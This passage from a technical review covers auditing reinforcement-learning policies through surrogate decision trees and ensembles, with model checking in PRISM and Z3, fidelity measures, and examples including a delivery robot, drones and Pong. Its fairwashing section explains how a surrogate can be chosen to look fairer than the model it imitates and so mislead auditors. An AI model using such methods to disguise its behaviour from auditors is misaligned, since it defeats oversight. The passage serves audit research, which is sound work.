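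Neufeld connected a theorem prover for this logic to agents learning a small version of Pac-Man. The norms were that Pac-Man must be benevolent, that eating a person isn't benevolent, and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. During training, an agent was punished whenever the prover could derive that its action was forbidden.

| Training | Prover also blocks forbidden actions during play | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
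|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | no | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| with punishments | no | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| ordinary | yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| with punishments | yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Punishments alone reduced violations by five-sixths. Blocking forbidden actions in an agent that had never learned the rule made it play much worse. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat blue ghosts, the punished agents went back to eating 0.851 ghosts per game, so the exception worked as intended.

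The same approach could supply labels for a model checker. The prover checks whether each state-action pair violates the norms, taking exceptions into account. Engineers could then limit the probability of violations with an ordinary PCTL bound, without writing every exception into the formula.

Contrary-to-duty obligations are also a problem here. If the agent ought to do a, and ought to do b if it doesn't do a, Neufeld's system punishes b as much as any other alternative to a. A label that records only "violation" or "no violation" would have the same defect, so an agent that apologised after a breach would score no better than one that did nothing.

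Drechsler and Plump give each property a priority instead of writing exceptions, and compare actions at the highest priority where their numbers of violations differ. If an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth violates "protection of life", with priority 100, while lying violates "truthfulness", with priority 50. The program selects the lie and still records it as a violation. Some properties, such as non-discrimination in their example, are hard constraints that rule out an action whenever there is an alternative without such a violation. If two actions have the same number of violations at every priority, the program reports that the ethical model doesn't rank either above the other. The scheme is easy to inspect but rigid, because a single violation at one priority outweighs any number at lower priorities.

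### What a formula about behaviour leaves out

The robot's 5% limit applies equally to all entries into the playground, whether the tree selected the short route or the robot strayed in by accident. Many people would judge a deliberate shortcut more harshly. Engineers can express part of this difference by labelling the choice of route as well as the place and setting a separate limit for each. The stricter form of "sees to it" also helps because it excludes outcomes that were certain anyway.

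Neither formula captures the robot's reasons. One policy might take the long route because children use the playground, and another because the playground has a steep path. Both policies produce the same Markov chain, so they get the same verdict. If the city levels the path, the second policy may start driving through the playground, and a check based on the old environment model would not detect this change.

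An experiment by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas shows a related gap between compliance and what a policy has learned. They trained agents on random grids, using a filter called a shield to block every action that would violate the obligation. The agents learned only from reward and complied throughout because of the shield. Without the shield, the average probability that their policies would satisfy the obligation was below 0.2, which a record of the shielded behaviour alone would not have revealed.

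Some rules are about reasons or states of mind, and whatever assigns the labels for these rules has to make the whole judgement. Drechsler and Plump describe an assistant that uses misleading emotional pressure to steer a user towards a decision. Their program rejects this if the state description includes "manipulates a person". But something else has to decide whether a conversation deserves that label, and if it wrongly leaves the label off, a formally correct program approves the manipulation. They note that the proof holds only relative to the chosen specification and world model.

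This gives the people who choose labels, priorities and thresholds considerable power over the verdict. Makarova and Abbas concede that a threshold of 0.5 can look arbitrary next to 0.51 or 0.99, but reply that engineers often derive such numbers from component failure rates and a broader argument about what is acceptable. Failure rates can show which thresholds are achievable. In the drone example, no policy can avoid the playground with probability above 0.998, but that doesn't determine whether 0.75 is good enough for the children below. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say stakeholders should decide that, based on a risk analysis. The children and their parents bear the risk, but neither paper includes a procedure for consulting them.

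*A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) shows one way to make these choices traceable. Its researchers, who study mental health through people's financial data, identified ethical issues through their institution's ethics review and a data protection impact assessment, and added others from the literature and the EU AI Act. They then wrote these issues as obligations and prohibitions in a deontic temporal logic. For the delivery robot, a similar record would show who decided that the gateway doesn't count as part of the playground, and who accepted 5%.

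## Checking the surrogate inside a model of its environment

The delivery robot's tree doesn't refer to a playground, so a model checker can't evaluate P≤0.05(◇ playground) on the tree alone. If the city moved the playground to the long route, the same tree would break the rule on 96% of visits. Engineers have to combine the tree with the environment model to check the rule.

### The robot's result

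Gross describes a PRISM model as commands grouped into modules, each with its own variables. The robot's variables are its battery level and location, and the tree supplies the conditions for choosing a route. Only the "short route" command can run when the battery is below 20%, and only the "long route" command can run otherwise. A larger tree translates the same way, with one condition for each leaf.

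The combined model is a Markov chain. From the junction it moves to "low battery" with probability 0.04 and to "normal battery" with probability 0.96. Let x(s) be the probability of ever entering the playground from state s. The model checker sets x to 1 in the playground and to 0 wherever the playground is out of reach. For every other state it solves

x(s) = Σ P(s,s′) · x(s′)

where P(s,s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. The short route always leads through the playground, so x(low battery) = 1. The long route goes wrong with probability 0.5%, so x(normal battery) = 0.005. At the junction this gives

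0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.005 = 0.0448

The tree enters the playground on 4.48% of visits and passes the 5% rule. Almost nine-tenths of that risk comes from the deliberate shortcut.

The tree passes by a thin margin and fails if the battery is low on more than about 4.5% of visits. If the share rises to 10% in winter, the probability becomes 10.45%, more than twice the limit, even though the tree is the same. Engineers who are unsure of a number in the environment model can repeat the check over a range of values and report where the verdict changes.

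### Toy Pong as a single formula

The robot's chain has only a few states, but no program can list all the states of a Pong game, which are infinite because positions and speeds are real numbers. Bastani and colleagues instead wrote the tree, the game and the rule as one logical formula and gave it to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a formula true.

"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" uses its own simpler version of Pong, because checking whether a tree ever loses Atari Pong would require a model of how the ball moves, which was not available. In the simpler game, a ball bounces off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The game ends if the ball reaches the bottom and misses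 the paddle.

"Never loses" covers an unlimited number of steps, but a formula of this kind can describe only a fixed number. Bastani and colleagues solved this with an inductive invariant, a condition that, once true, is certain to become true again. They assumed that the ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so it needs at most 40 steps to travel down the screen and back up. If every ball that starts in the upper half is back there within 40 steps, the same argument applies to its next trip, and the game never ends.

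The tree divides the state space with straight boundaries, and so do the rules for bouncing. Within each of the resulting regions, the next state is a linear function of the current one. The formula is

(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φ₄₀ ∧ ψ₀) ⟹ (ψ₁ ∨ … ∨ ψ₄₀)

where φₜ means that the state at step t follows from the previous state under the tree and the game's rules, and ψₜ means that the ball is in the upper half at step t. (The paper's definition of φₜ joins the regions with "or" where it needs "and". This must be a misprint, because with "or" the next state could be anything and no proof could succeed.)

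Z3 checks whether any values satisfy the negation of this formula. If none do, the tree never loses from any of the starting states. If some do, they describe a losing run.

The extracted tree had 31 nodes and had averaged the maximum score of 250 over 50 games. Z3 still found the losing run mentioned earlier, in which the paddle oscillates and misses the ball. By examining this run, the researchers found a region of the state space where the tree chose a clearly poor action, so they added a node at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. Another repair was to keep the original tree and make the paddle one unit longer. Z3 proved that no losing run remained after either repair. Each check took just under five seconds.

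It is possible to change the policy, as the extra node does, or the environment, as the longer paddle does. The robot's operator has similar options, such as lowering the battery threshold in the tree or asking the city to put a gate on the playground. Adding a gate to the environment model would be enough to obtain a proof, but the proof would not apply to the real playground until somebody installed the gate.

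### What a short check misses

For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues had no such invariant and the physics isn't linear, so they used a linear approximation and checked only the first ten steps. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up for those ten steps, which last a fifth of a second in the standard simulation.

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a short check can miss. They used VIPER to extract 21 new cart-pole trees, with leaf limits ranging from 2 to 128, and tried to prove each one safe for 200 steps. No tree passed, and for 20 of them they found actual runs that failed before step 200.

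They looked more closely at three of the trees that earned nearly the maximum reward. All three passed a ten-step check, but one failed from 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starting states, a fault that a test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly miss. The reward in cart-pole is the number of steps before a failure, so it measures the safety rule, but averaging over many starts hides the few that fail. These results don't refute the 2018 proof, which concerned a different tree and a task in which the cart also had to move to the right.

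The verifier of König and colleagues starts with a box that contains every permitted starting state. It cuts the box along the tree's boundaries, so each piece lies in one leaf and has one action. For each piece, it computes a new box that contains every state the action can lead to. It repeats this until a box extends beyond the safe region or the horizon ends. The new boxes are slightly too large, so a reported failure may be a false alarm, but a tree that passes is safe in the model.

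The number of boxes grows with the size of the tree and the number of steps. In a second experiment, König and colleagues started with trees trained by SYMPOL and retrained them from the states that led to failures. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps they could prove safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Most runs then ended because the verifier ran out of memory, and no tree was proved safe for 200 steps. The average reward fell from 496 to 423. The method worked better on mountain car, where the rule was to reach the top within 200 steps. There, 53 of 60 runs ended with a complete proof, compared with 46 of 60 when the researchers retrained from ordinary starting states.

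These limits are partly fundamental. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) showed that the general problem is undecidable even for the simplest dynamics, so no algorithm can answer every case correctly. With a fixed horizon, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so the hardest cases probably take exponential time. The paper also points out that real machines move continuously, and that checking them only at separate moments weakens the guarantee. If the model records a delivery robot's position once a second, the robot could cut across a corner of the playground between two records.

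### Tree ensembles

On hard tasks, a single tree may need thousands of nodes to copy a network. A tree ensemble instead combines several smaller trees. Each tree gives every action a score, and the policy takes the action with the highest total. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024), Jain, Cascioli and colleagues extracted ensembles of 5 to 30 trees from trained networks and checked whether the resulting policies could ever reach an unsafe state.

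Predicate abstraction groups states by which of a few conditions they satisfy. For the robot, the conditions might be "the battery is below 20%" and "the robot is in the playground".

1. Put all states with the same answers into one group.
2. Link group A to group B if A contains at least one state from which the policy's action can lead into B.
3. Look for a path of links from a starting group to an unsafe one. If there is none, the policy is safe.
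4. If there is a path, test whether a real run follows it. The links may depend on different states in the same group, in which case the path is a false alarm.
5. After a false alarm, add a question that separates those states and start again.

Step 2 requires a search through all the states in a group, for which Jain and colleagues use Veritas, a solver built for tree ensembles. Veritas accepts only limits on single variables, such as "battery between 0 and 20", but a link may depend on a relation between variables, such as y − x = 3. The researchers therefore express each relation as extra trees in the ensemble. If a state violates the relation, these trees lower an action's score so far that the action can't be selected, so Veritas can't return that state as a solution.

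Their benchmarks included stacking blocks, delivering packages, an Airbus logistics problem and a small wheeled robot. Except on the smallest block-stacking problems, Veritas was at least ten times faster than Z3 or Gurobi, a general-purpose optimiser. With one exception, the ensembles were also faster to check than the networks they imitated, often by orders of magnitude. The researchers proved some ensembles safe within seconds, while checking the corresponding networks reached the 12-hour limit without an answer. The ensembles chose the same action as the networks close to 100% of the time on almost all benchmarks except the Airbus problem.

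On most benchmarks, Jain and colleagues discarded any ensemble that had already behaved unsafely in simulation. This is sensible when choosing a policy to deploy, but an auditor who did the same might discard evidence of a fault in the network. On the wheeled robot, one network could drive into a wall, but the ensembles that imitated it turned away at the last step, which Jain and colleagues call a coincidence of training. An auditor who checked only those ensembles would have missed the network's fault.

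A newer method avoids predicates. In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller store sets of states as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that represent a yes-or-no function of many bits. Their search begins with all starting states. In each round, it divides the current set by the action the ensemble selects and computes all possible next states at once. It stops when it reaches an unsafe state or finds no new states. Schubert and Höller report that it is faster and verifies more policies than predicate abstraction. Their method requires variables with finitely many values, so it doesn't apply directly to the wheeled robot.

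In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues automate the kind of repair that Bastani and colleagues made by hand. Their program searches for unsafe runs and identifies the decision after which safety was no longer certain. If a car stops correctly at 17 red lights and then drives too fast, only the last decision needs to change. The program then looks for the smallest change to the leaf scores that makes the ensemble choose differently in that state. Cascioli and colleagues report that repeating this made policies safer on almost all of their benchmarks without reducing how often the policies reached the goal. In some cases a verifier then proved the repaired policy safe. Such a repair would be a mistake in an audit, because it changes the surrogate's behaviour where the network may still be at fault.

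None of these ensemble checks could confirm that the robot follows its 5% rule, because they treat every possible outcome alike, however unlikely. The robot can stray into the playground even on the long route, so every policy would fail them. Checking a rule about probabilities, such as this one, requires a probabilistic model.

### Drone teams in PRISM

Farooq and Iqbal built such a model for their drone teams, using the trees that matched the network on 97.9% of held-out decisions. Each message between drones is one of 128 codes. Of the 50 hand-designed features, the 15 about space raised agreement with the network from 78.2% to 89.4%, the 20 about communication raised it to 94.7%, and the 15 about the task raised it to 97.9%.

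PRISM can evaluate a split only if the environment model tracks the quantities the split tests. If the delivery robot's tree split on the time since the last charge, the model would need a clock. Farooq and Iqbal therefore require that every split be computable from the model's state variables, such as the drones' positions, velocities and messages. Their translator rejects any split that fails this requirement, but every split in their trees met it.

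Some features were easy to convert. On a grid of whole numbers, "distance at most 3.5" is the same test as "squared distance at most 12". Other features needed additional variables, such as one that measures how varied a drone's last five actions were, which requires the model to store those actions. The network also gives each neighbour's message a learned weight. The researchers replaced these weights with a table of four levels, which matched the network's weights in 96.2% of held-out states.

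PRISM needs finitely many states, and this also affects which networks engineers can check. Farooq and Iqbal tried two other types of network, in which drones exchange lists of real numbers instead of codes. To keep the number of states finite, they first had to sort these messages into 128 clusters. Agreement was then only 84.7% for one type and 86.3% for the other.

### One pair of drones at a time

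The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of drones, but a collision involves only two of them. Farooq and Iqbal therefore build a separate model for each pair, with about 160,000 reachable states, and add up the results:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide)

The sum runs over 10 pairs for five drones and 21 pairs for seven. It can exceed the true probability, because it counts a run twice if two pairs collide, but it can't be lower than the true probability if the figures for the pairs are correct. For three drones, the researchers could also check the joint model directly. The sum was 0.12% and the direct result was 0.10%.

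Farooq and Iqbal report that a team of five drones satisfied 16 of 18 PCTL formulas, including all five on safety. The whole check took 52 minutes with five drones and 3 hours and 46 minutes with seven.

| Requirement | Limit | Result for five drones |
|---|---|---|
| two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% |
| a drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% |
| drones always keep their minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% |
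| the team gets stuck | at most 2% | 0.8% |
| drones always stay in contact | at least 90% | 94.3% |
| the team captures all targets within 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% (failed) |
| drones take on different roles | at least 75% | 68.8% (failed) |

The count of 16 is doubtful. Another formula, which the paper counts as satisfied, requires the team to capture at least three targets with probability 70% or more. There are only three targets, and episodes last at most 200 steps, so this is the same event as capturing all targets within 200 steps. Its probability can't be both 43.8% and at least 70%. The correct count would then be at most 15, although the error doesn't affect the safety formulas.

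The description of the starting positions doesn't fit the results either. The paper places drones uniformly at random on 400 cells. If two drones could start in the same cell, each pair would have a 0.25% chance of colliding at the start. The collision probabilities for pairs in the seven-drone team are between 0.008% and 0.042%, so the model must exclude shared starting cells. Anyone who reuses these results would need to know which starts the model allows.

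### The approximations in the drone model

Farooq and Iqbal say openly that they verify an approximation and do not claim that its errors are all on the safe side. They acknowledge the following simplifications:

- The trees choose a different action from the networks on about 2% of held-out decisions.
- The model adds random mistakes to each tree. A leaf's action occurs with a probability equal to the leaf's purity, the share of held-out records there that have this action. Otherwise the drone takes a random alternative. Without these mistakes, the collision probability falls from 0.3% to 0.25%.
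- When PRISM checks one pair, the other drones follow random patterns that the researchers estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. The patterns distinguish only 48 situations.
- Formulas about cooperation may miss effects that pass through a chain of more than two messages.
- The world is a grid with simple movement, and the results apply only to the starting positions used in the model.

The estimated behaviour of the other drones matters most for the collision limit. When Farooq and Iqbal halved the data behind these estimates, the collision probability shifted by 0.08 percentage points. In a worst-case calculation for seven drones, they allow an error of this size for every pair, for a total of 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points. This error alone exceeds the 1% limit, although they write that the total would still be well below it. Even for five drones, the same calculation gives 0.3 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.1%.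 The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because 0.08 points was the shift for the whole team, not for one pair. But this also means the paper has no valid worst-case bound for this error.

The researchers propose a sounder approach for future work, in which they would give PRISM a range for each estimated probability and compute the worst result within those ranges. They expect this to raise the collision figure from 0.3% to about 0.8%, still below the limit. The ranges would account for uncertainty about the other drones, but not for the difference between the trees and the networks, which they examined separately by simulating the networks.

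### Reading a tree with 1,800 tests

A drone's tree is hard to check by reading, although researchers often choose trees because people can read them. A person can follow a single decision, since a path from root to leaf has at most 15 tests. But the tree has about 1,800 leaves, and at one minute per leaf, reading them all would take 30 hours for each drone. The reader would also have to understand features such as the variety of recent actions. Reducing the depth to 10 doesn't solve the problem, because such a tree can still have up to 1,023 tests and copies the network less closely.

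Farooq and Iqbal call the full trees "verifiable artifacts" but suggest that auditors read small extracts. An auditor would trace the paths to leaves where collisions are likely, which gives subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes. Farooq and Iqbal also list the most common tests. The distance to the nearest target comes first, with 18% of the splits. An extract can help explain a known danger, but somebody has to find the dangerous leaves first. A count of common tests doesn't show what the drones do in a rare situation.

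Even small trees can need a solver. The Pong tree had only 31 nodes, but the researchers discovered its poor action by examining the losing run that Z3 found.

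## Measuring how closely the surrogate matches the network

An auditor who has checked the delivery robot's tree still needs to know how closely it matches the network. Researchers measure this fidelity in several ways, which can rank the same two surrogates in opposite orders. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "fidelity" in an unrelated sense, for the result of a test of explanations that identify important inputs. Researchers remove those inputs and measure how much the agent's performance falls, without comparing two policies.

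### Five measures

In the table, net(s) and sur(s) are the actions the network and the surrogate take in state s, and 1{…} is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Formula | Where the states come from |
|---|---|---|
| action agreement | (1/m) Σ 1{sur(s) = net(s)} | m states from the network's runs, the surrogate's runs or a grid |
| difference in return | R(sur) − R(net), where R is the average total reward per episode | each policy's own runs |
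| error in the value function | √((1/m) Σ (V_sur(s) − V_net(s))²) / V_max, where V_max is the largest absolute value | each policy's own runs from m shared starting states |
| distance between action distributions | 1 − Σ min(p_sur(a), p_net(a)), averaged over states | the same choices as for action agreement |
| whole-episode agreement | share of episodes in which sur(s) = net(s) at every step | runs of either policy |

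Action agreement counts every sampled state equally, so the result depends on which states are sampled. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses the states that the network visits. The theory behind VIPER uses the states from the surrogate's own runs. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) uses an evenly spaced grid where the state space is small enough. An auditor needs both the network's runs and the surrogate's, because the network will act in the states it visits, while the model checker explores the states the surrogate visits. For example, if only the tree steers the robot onto the grass verge, agreement on the network's runs doesn't show what the network would do there.

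High agreement may also mean that the network rarely varies its action. In Ms. Pac-Man, one of the networks Qian and colleagues trained took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so every surrogate matched it. The robot's one-leaf tree, which always takes the long route, reaches 96% agreement because the network usually takes that route too.

When actions are continuous, two policies almost never choose the same number, so researchers measure the size of the error. *ORCAID* uses the mean squared error on test data. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) adds R², the share of the variation in the network's actions that the surrogate accounts for. Its tree chooses from a fixed set of torques, so some error would remain however well it copied the network. Both measures are averages and can hide a few large errors, so the 2026 paper also reports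 the average return and the share of episodes in which the tree keeps its balance for 1,000 steps.

Comparing returns accounts for drift, because each policy is run on the states that its own actions lead to. But two policies can earn the same return while taking different actions. The value-function error compares expected returns from many starting states and has the same weakness.

If a policy chooses at random, an auditor can compare the probabilities directly. The distance in the table is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no action in common. Two policies can be a small distance apart and still favor different actions. In an example from *SafeAdapt* (2026), one policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, and another gives them 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39. The distance is only 0.08, but the most probable action changes from the first to the third.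 If only the first two actions are safe and the deployed policy always takes its most probable action, this change makes the policy unsafe, even though the total probability of the safe actions rises from 0.60 to 0.61. *SafeAdapt* proves that this can't happen if the total for two safe actions is above 2/3, because one of them must then be more probable than any unsafe action.

Whole-episode agreement is the strictest measure. If a surrogate agrees with the network in 99% of states and its errors are independent, it matches the network throughout a 20-step episode only 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. The drones' trees have 97.9% agreement, so under the same assumption one drone's tree would match throughout a 200-step episode about 1.4% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share may be higher. The result doesn't depend on whether the auditor samples the surrogate's runs or the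 network's, because two policies that have agreed so far face the same probabilities for the next state. However, the measure counts a harmless disagreement as much as a serious one.

*DreamTest* (2026) describes a method for finding failures of trained agents, in which a learned model imitates the agent and its simulator together. The researchers compare episodes by checking whether the model reproduces the agent's actions, whether its states track a real run, and whether its episodes end at about the right time. For actions, R² was 0.82 on a parking task, 0.79 on a simulated humanoid and 0.64 on DonkeyCar, where the agent drives from camera images. They consider this sufficient because the model only has to rank likely failures, which the real simulator then checks. Proofs about a surrogate usually don't get a second check like this.

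### When the measures conflict

Dahlin and colleagues compared agreement and value-function error on the mountain car task. They fitted ordinary trees of depths 2 to 9 and "soft" trees, in which every node weighs all the features and outputs a probability of branching right. They measured agreement on a grid of 10,000 states and value-function error from 400 starting states. For the ordinary trees, agreement rose steadily with depth, and trees of depth 7 or more earned about as much as the network or slightly more. The value-function error barely changed, growing slightly with depth. They concluded that agreement predicted performance better than value-function error did in this task.

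On cart-pole, neither measure clearly tracked the return of the soft trees. Dahlin and colleagues think the grid may be the reason. It covers all positions and angles short of failure, but every episode starts with the pole almost upright and the cart near the centre, so a good policy may rarely reach many of the tested states.

Their third task was a racing game played from images, for which no grid is feasible, so they measured agreement on held-out frames. Some of their surrogates were kernel machines, which classify a new image by its similarity to stored examples. These agreed with the network on at most about 60% of frames and could not usefully drive the car. The best surrogates reached 100% agreement and scored as well as the network. That result may be less impressive than it looks, because the held-out frames may have been copies of training frames. They were a random tenth of the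 recorded laps, and the car always started from the same point. The ten laps on each of the three single tracks gave 2,310, 2,500 and 3,320 frames, all multiples of ten, which is consistent with ten identical laps.

Qian and colleagues compared two surrogates on Lunar Lander and found that the one that agreed with the network more often earned a lower return. They extracted a tree and a logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the features, from a network trained with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns a Q-function. The tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return, while the logistic regression agreed in 73.0% and earned 198.4%. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one.

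That order makes sense for choosing a policy to deploy. For an audit, 198.4% is a warning, like the high scores of the MoËT mixtures on the same task. The tree isn't a good audit model either, since it picks a different action from the network in more than a fifth of the states.

How closely the surrogate matches the network also depends on the states used to fit it. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, which describes an earlier version of the method, Qian and Zhao (2025) fitted the surrogates for Ms. Pac-Man to just 36 states, reconstructed from points on the boundaries between groups of similar decisions. *ReShap* replaced these with all the states the network visited, so the surrogate learns from situations that actually arise.

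### A policy that agrees on 99% of decisions and earns nothing

Bastani and colleagues prove, in their Theorem 2.3, that ranking two policies by agreement can put them in the wrong order. Their example is in effect a corridor, which can be any length. In one instance, the cells are numbered from −99 to 99, and the agent starts at 0 and can step left or right. From cell −98 it can also step down into a side room, which gives a reward of 300. Cell 99 gives 299.5 and cell −99 gives nothing. The episode ends after the agent reaches the side room or either end of the corridor, and the horizon is 300 steps.

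The network walks left to cell −98 and steps down into the side room. One of the two surrogates always steps left, and the other always steps right.

| Surrogate | Agreement on its own run | Reward | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| always left | 99 of 100 decisions | 0 | 1 |
| always right | 1 of 100 decisions | 299.5 | 0.0017 |

The always-left policy makes a single mistake when it walks past the side room, and this costs the entire 300. The always-right policy disagrees with the network 99 times. The first 98 disagreements cost nothing, because the agent would still have time to turn round and reach the side room. Only the step into cell 99 has a price, which is 0.5. The last column of the table divides these losses by the horizon of 300. (The published proof gives the rates of disagreement as 1/H and 1 − 1/H. It overlooks that both runs end after a third of the horizon, but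 the ranking is still correct.)

Bastani and colleagues use the theorem to justify weighting states by the reward at stake, which is sound for a tree that will replace the network. But the same corridor shows that a surrogate can nearly match the network's reward and still mislead an auditor. The always-right policy earns 99.8% of the network's reward by walking in the opposite direction. If the right half of the corridor were a playground, a check of this surrogate would find a violation on every run, though the network never goes there. The check would find no violations if the playground were on the left, even though the network would walk through it every time.

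### Reward at stake and norms at stake

VIPER may give low weight to the decisions that an ethical rule covers, as in the example of the robot at the junction, so the tree could be least accurate on those decisions. This argument assumes that the reward leaves out what the rule protects, and that the tree or its training set is too small to capture everything the network does. As of October 2026, it appears that no one has published a test of this argument.

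Suppose the record for the delivery robot contains 1,000 states, 100 of them at the junction, and the robot's battery is low in four of those 100. The reward counts only delivery time, so taking the wrong route at the junction lowers the expected reward by just 0.1. VIPER therefore gives each junction state a weight of 0.1, while the average weight elsewhere is 2. The four low-battery states together have 0.4 of the total weight of 1,810. If VIPER draws a training set of 1,000 states, it draws 0.22 low-battery junction states on average, and about 80% of such training sets contain none. CART then has no example of the shortcut through the playground. Plain imitation would have kept all four low-battery states. If the two routes were worth the same, the junction states would have zero weight and VIPER would never draw them.

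The network's choices may also be less regular in such states, because training did little to favor one action over another. A tree needs more splits to copy irregular choices, and reward weighting leaves it fewer examples to learn from.

The argument no longer applies if the reward includes a large enough penalty for entering the playground, since the weights then reflect the rule. It also matters less for large trees and large training sets. VIPER draws a new training set in every round, so some of its trees may include the shortcut, but if it selects the final tree by reward, those trees have little advantage.

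The closest evidence is indirect. Jain and colleagues found with a wheeled robot that a surrogate can miss the one step that matters for safety, but they did not compare different weightings. Researchers could easily test the effect of weighting directly by extracting two trees of the same size from one network, one with VIPER's weights and one without, and comparing how often each tree agrees with the network in the states that a rule covers.

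One possible remedy is to train a second Q-function that predicts violations of the norm instead of reward, and to weight each state by how much the choice of action can change the probability of a violation. At the robot's junction, this weight is 1 − 0.005 = 0.995, and on an empty stretch of pavement it is close to zero. The rest of VIPER could stay as it is. Using only these weights would be risky, because a tree that copies the network near playgrounds and drives badly elsewhere may drift into states the network never reaches. Combining them with VIPER's original reward-based weights would probably work better.

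### Fairwashing

An operator with something to hide could look for a surrogate that behaves better than the network. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues showed in *Fairwashing* (2019) that such surrogates can be found for classifiers, which make one decision per person. Neither this study nor its successor involved policies that act over many steps.

The experiments used random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, trained on two data sets. Adult Income comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. ProPublica Recidivism contains records of offenders in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Unfairness was the difference in the share of people who receive a positive prediction between men and women in the census data, and between Black and white people in the Florida data.

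Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λ · K

where disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the classifier give different answers, K is the number of rules, β sets the importance of looking fair, and λ penalises long lists. Among the candidates with at most half the classifier's unfairness, the researchers chose the one with the highest agreement.

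| Data set | Agreement with the classifier | Unfairness of the classifier | Unfairness of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 |
| ProPublica Recidivism | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 |

On Adult Income, gender also fell from second place to last in a ranking of features by influence. The recidivism result is weaker, because any auditor should be suspicious of 74.8% agreement.

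In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) obtained much higher agreement. They used four data sets, four definitions of fairness and several types of classifier, including neural networks. Logistic regressions with less than half the classifier's unfairness still agreed with it on more than 92% of people in Adult Income, 96% in a bank's marketing data, 81% in COMPAS (which also holds records of offenders in Florida) and 90% in data on credit card defaults. The credit card result is less alarming because the original classifiers had an unfairness of only 0.01 to 0.04 there, so halving it required few changes.

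Testing the surrogates on new people did not reliably reveal their flaws, because most performed about as well as before. Replacing the classifier did not reliably reveal the flaws either. One surrogate agreed with the neural network it was built for on 95% of people, and with three other classifiers on 93% to 95%.

A surrogate can agree with a classifier on most people and still misstate the gap in approval rates between two groups. Suppose the classifier approves 60 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in the other, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that refuses five of the people approved in the first group and approves five of those refused in the second halves the gap, but still agrees with the classifier on 95% of people. If one group is small, even less disagreement can distort the gap this much. When a group makes up 10% of the population, changing the answer for 1% of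 all people, all of them in that group, can move the gap by 10 points.

A surrogate can mislead even if nobody intends it to. Many surrogates can agree with the network equally often but differ in how fair they look, and an extraction algorithm that ignores fairness may return any of them. A doctored surrogate might be easier to spot with a sequential policy, because one changed action affects all the states that follow. But the example of the robot at the junction suggests that this protection is limited, since a tree could leave out the shortcut through the playground and still end up at the same customer's door.

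### Measuring agreement where the rule applies

The most direct solution is to measure agreement only in the states the rule covers. For the robot, these include visits to the junction when its battery is low, where the one-leaf tree's agreement falls from 96% to zero. An auditor can find such states by using the environment model to look for those where the choice of action changes the probability of a violation.

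To be 95% confident that the tree disagrees with the network in fewer than 1% of the states relevant to an ethical rule, an auditor needs 299 independent samples of those states without a single disagreement, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. These states may be rare, and if they make up only 4% of visits, collecting 299 of them takes about 7,500 ordinary visits. An auditor who can feed chosen observations to the network needs only the 299 queries.

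For classifiers, the equivalent is to measure agreement separately for each affected group. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest that low agreement in particular subgroups might reveal fairwashing, but did not test this. It would fail in the example with 200 people, where agreement is 95% in both groups, but the changes in one group all hurt its members and the changes in the other all help. An auditor should therefore also record which action replaces which. A tree that disagrees with the network on 2% of visits is much more worrying if it takes the long route every time the network takes the short one.

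Aïvodji and colleagues also computed the lowest and highest unfairness among all surrogates with a given agreement. The range was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, which fits their finding that fairwashing was easier on Adult Income. An auditor could do the same with violation probabilities. If the network takes the short route on 4% of visits, trees with at least 96% agreement can take it on 0% to 8% of visits, and their probabilities of entering the playground range from 0.5% to 8.46%. The 5% limit is within that range, so agreement alone does not determine whether such a tree passes.

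A second source of information can help if the operator might be dishonest. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) describes a test that compares the answers an auditor receives with separate, imperfect data about the same model. On Adult Income, the test detected manipulation 80% of the time when the operator changed answers at random across the protected group, and 70% of the time when the operator used positive discrimination, the paper's main technique. For the delivery robot, the second source could be a log of the routes it has driven.

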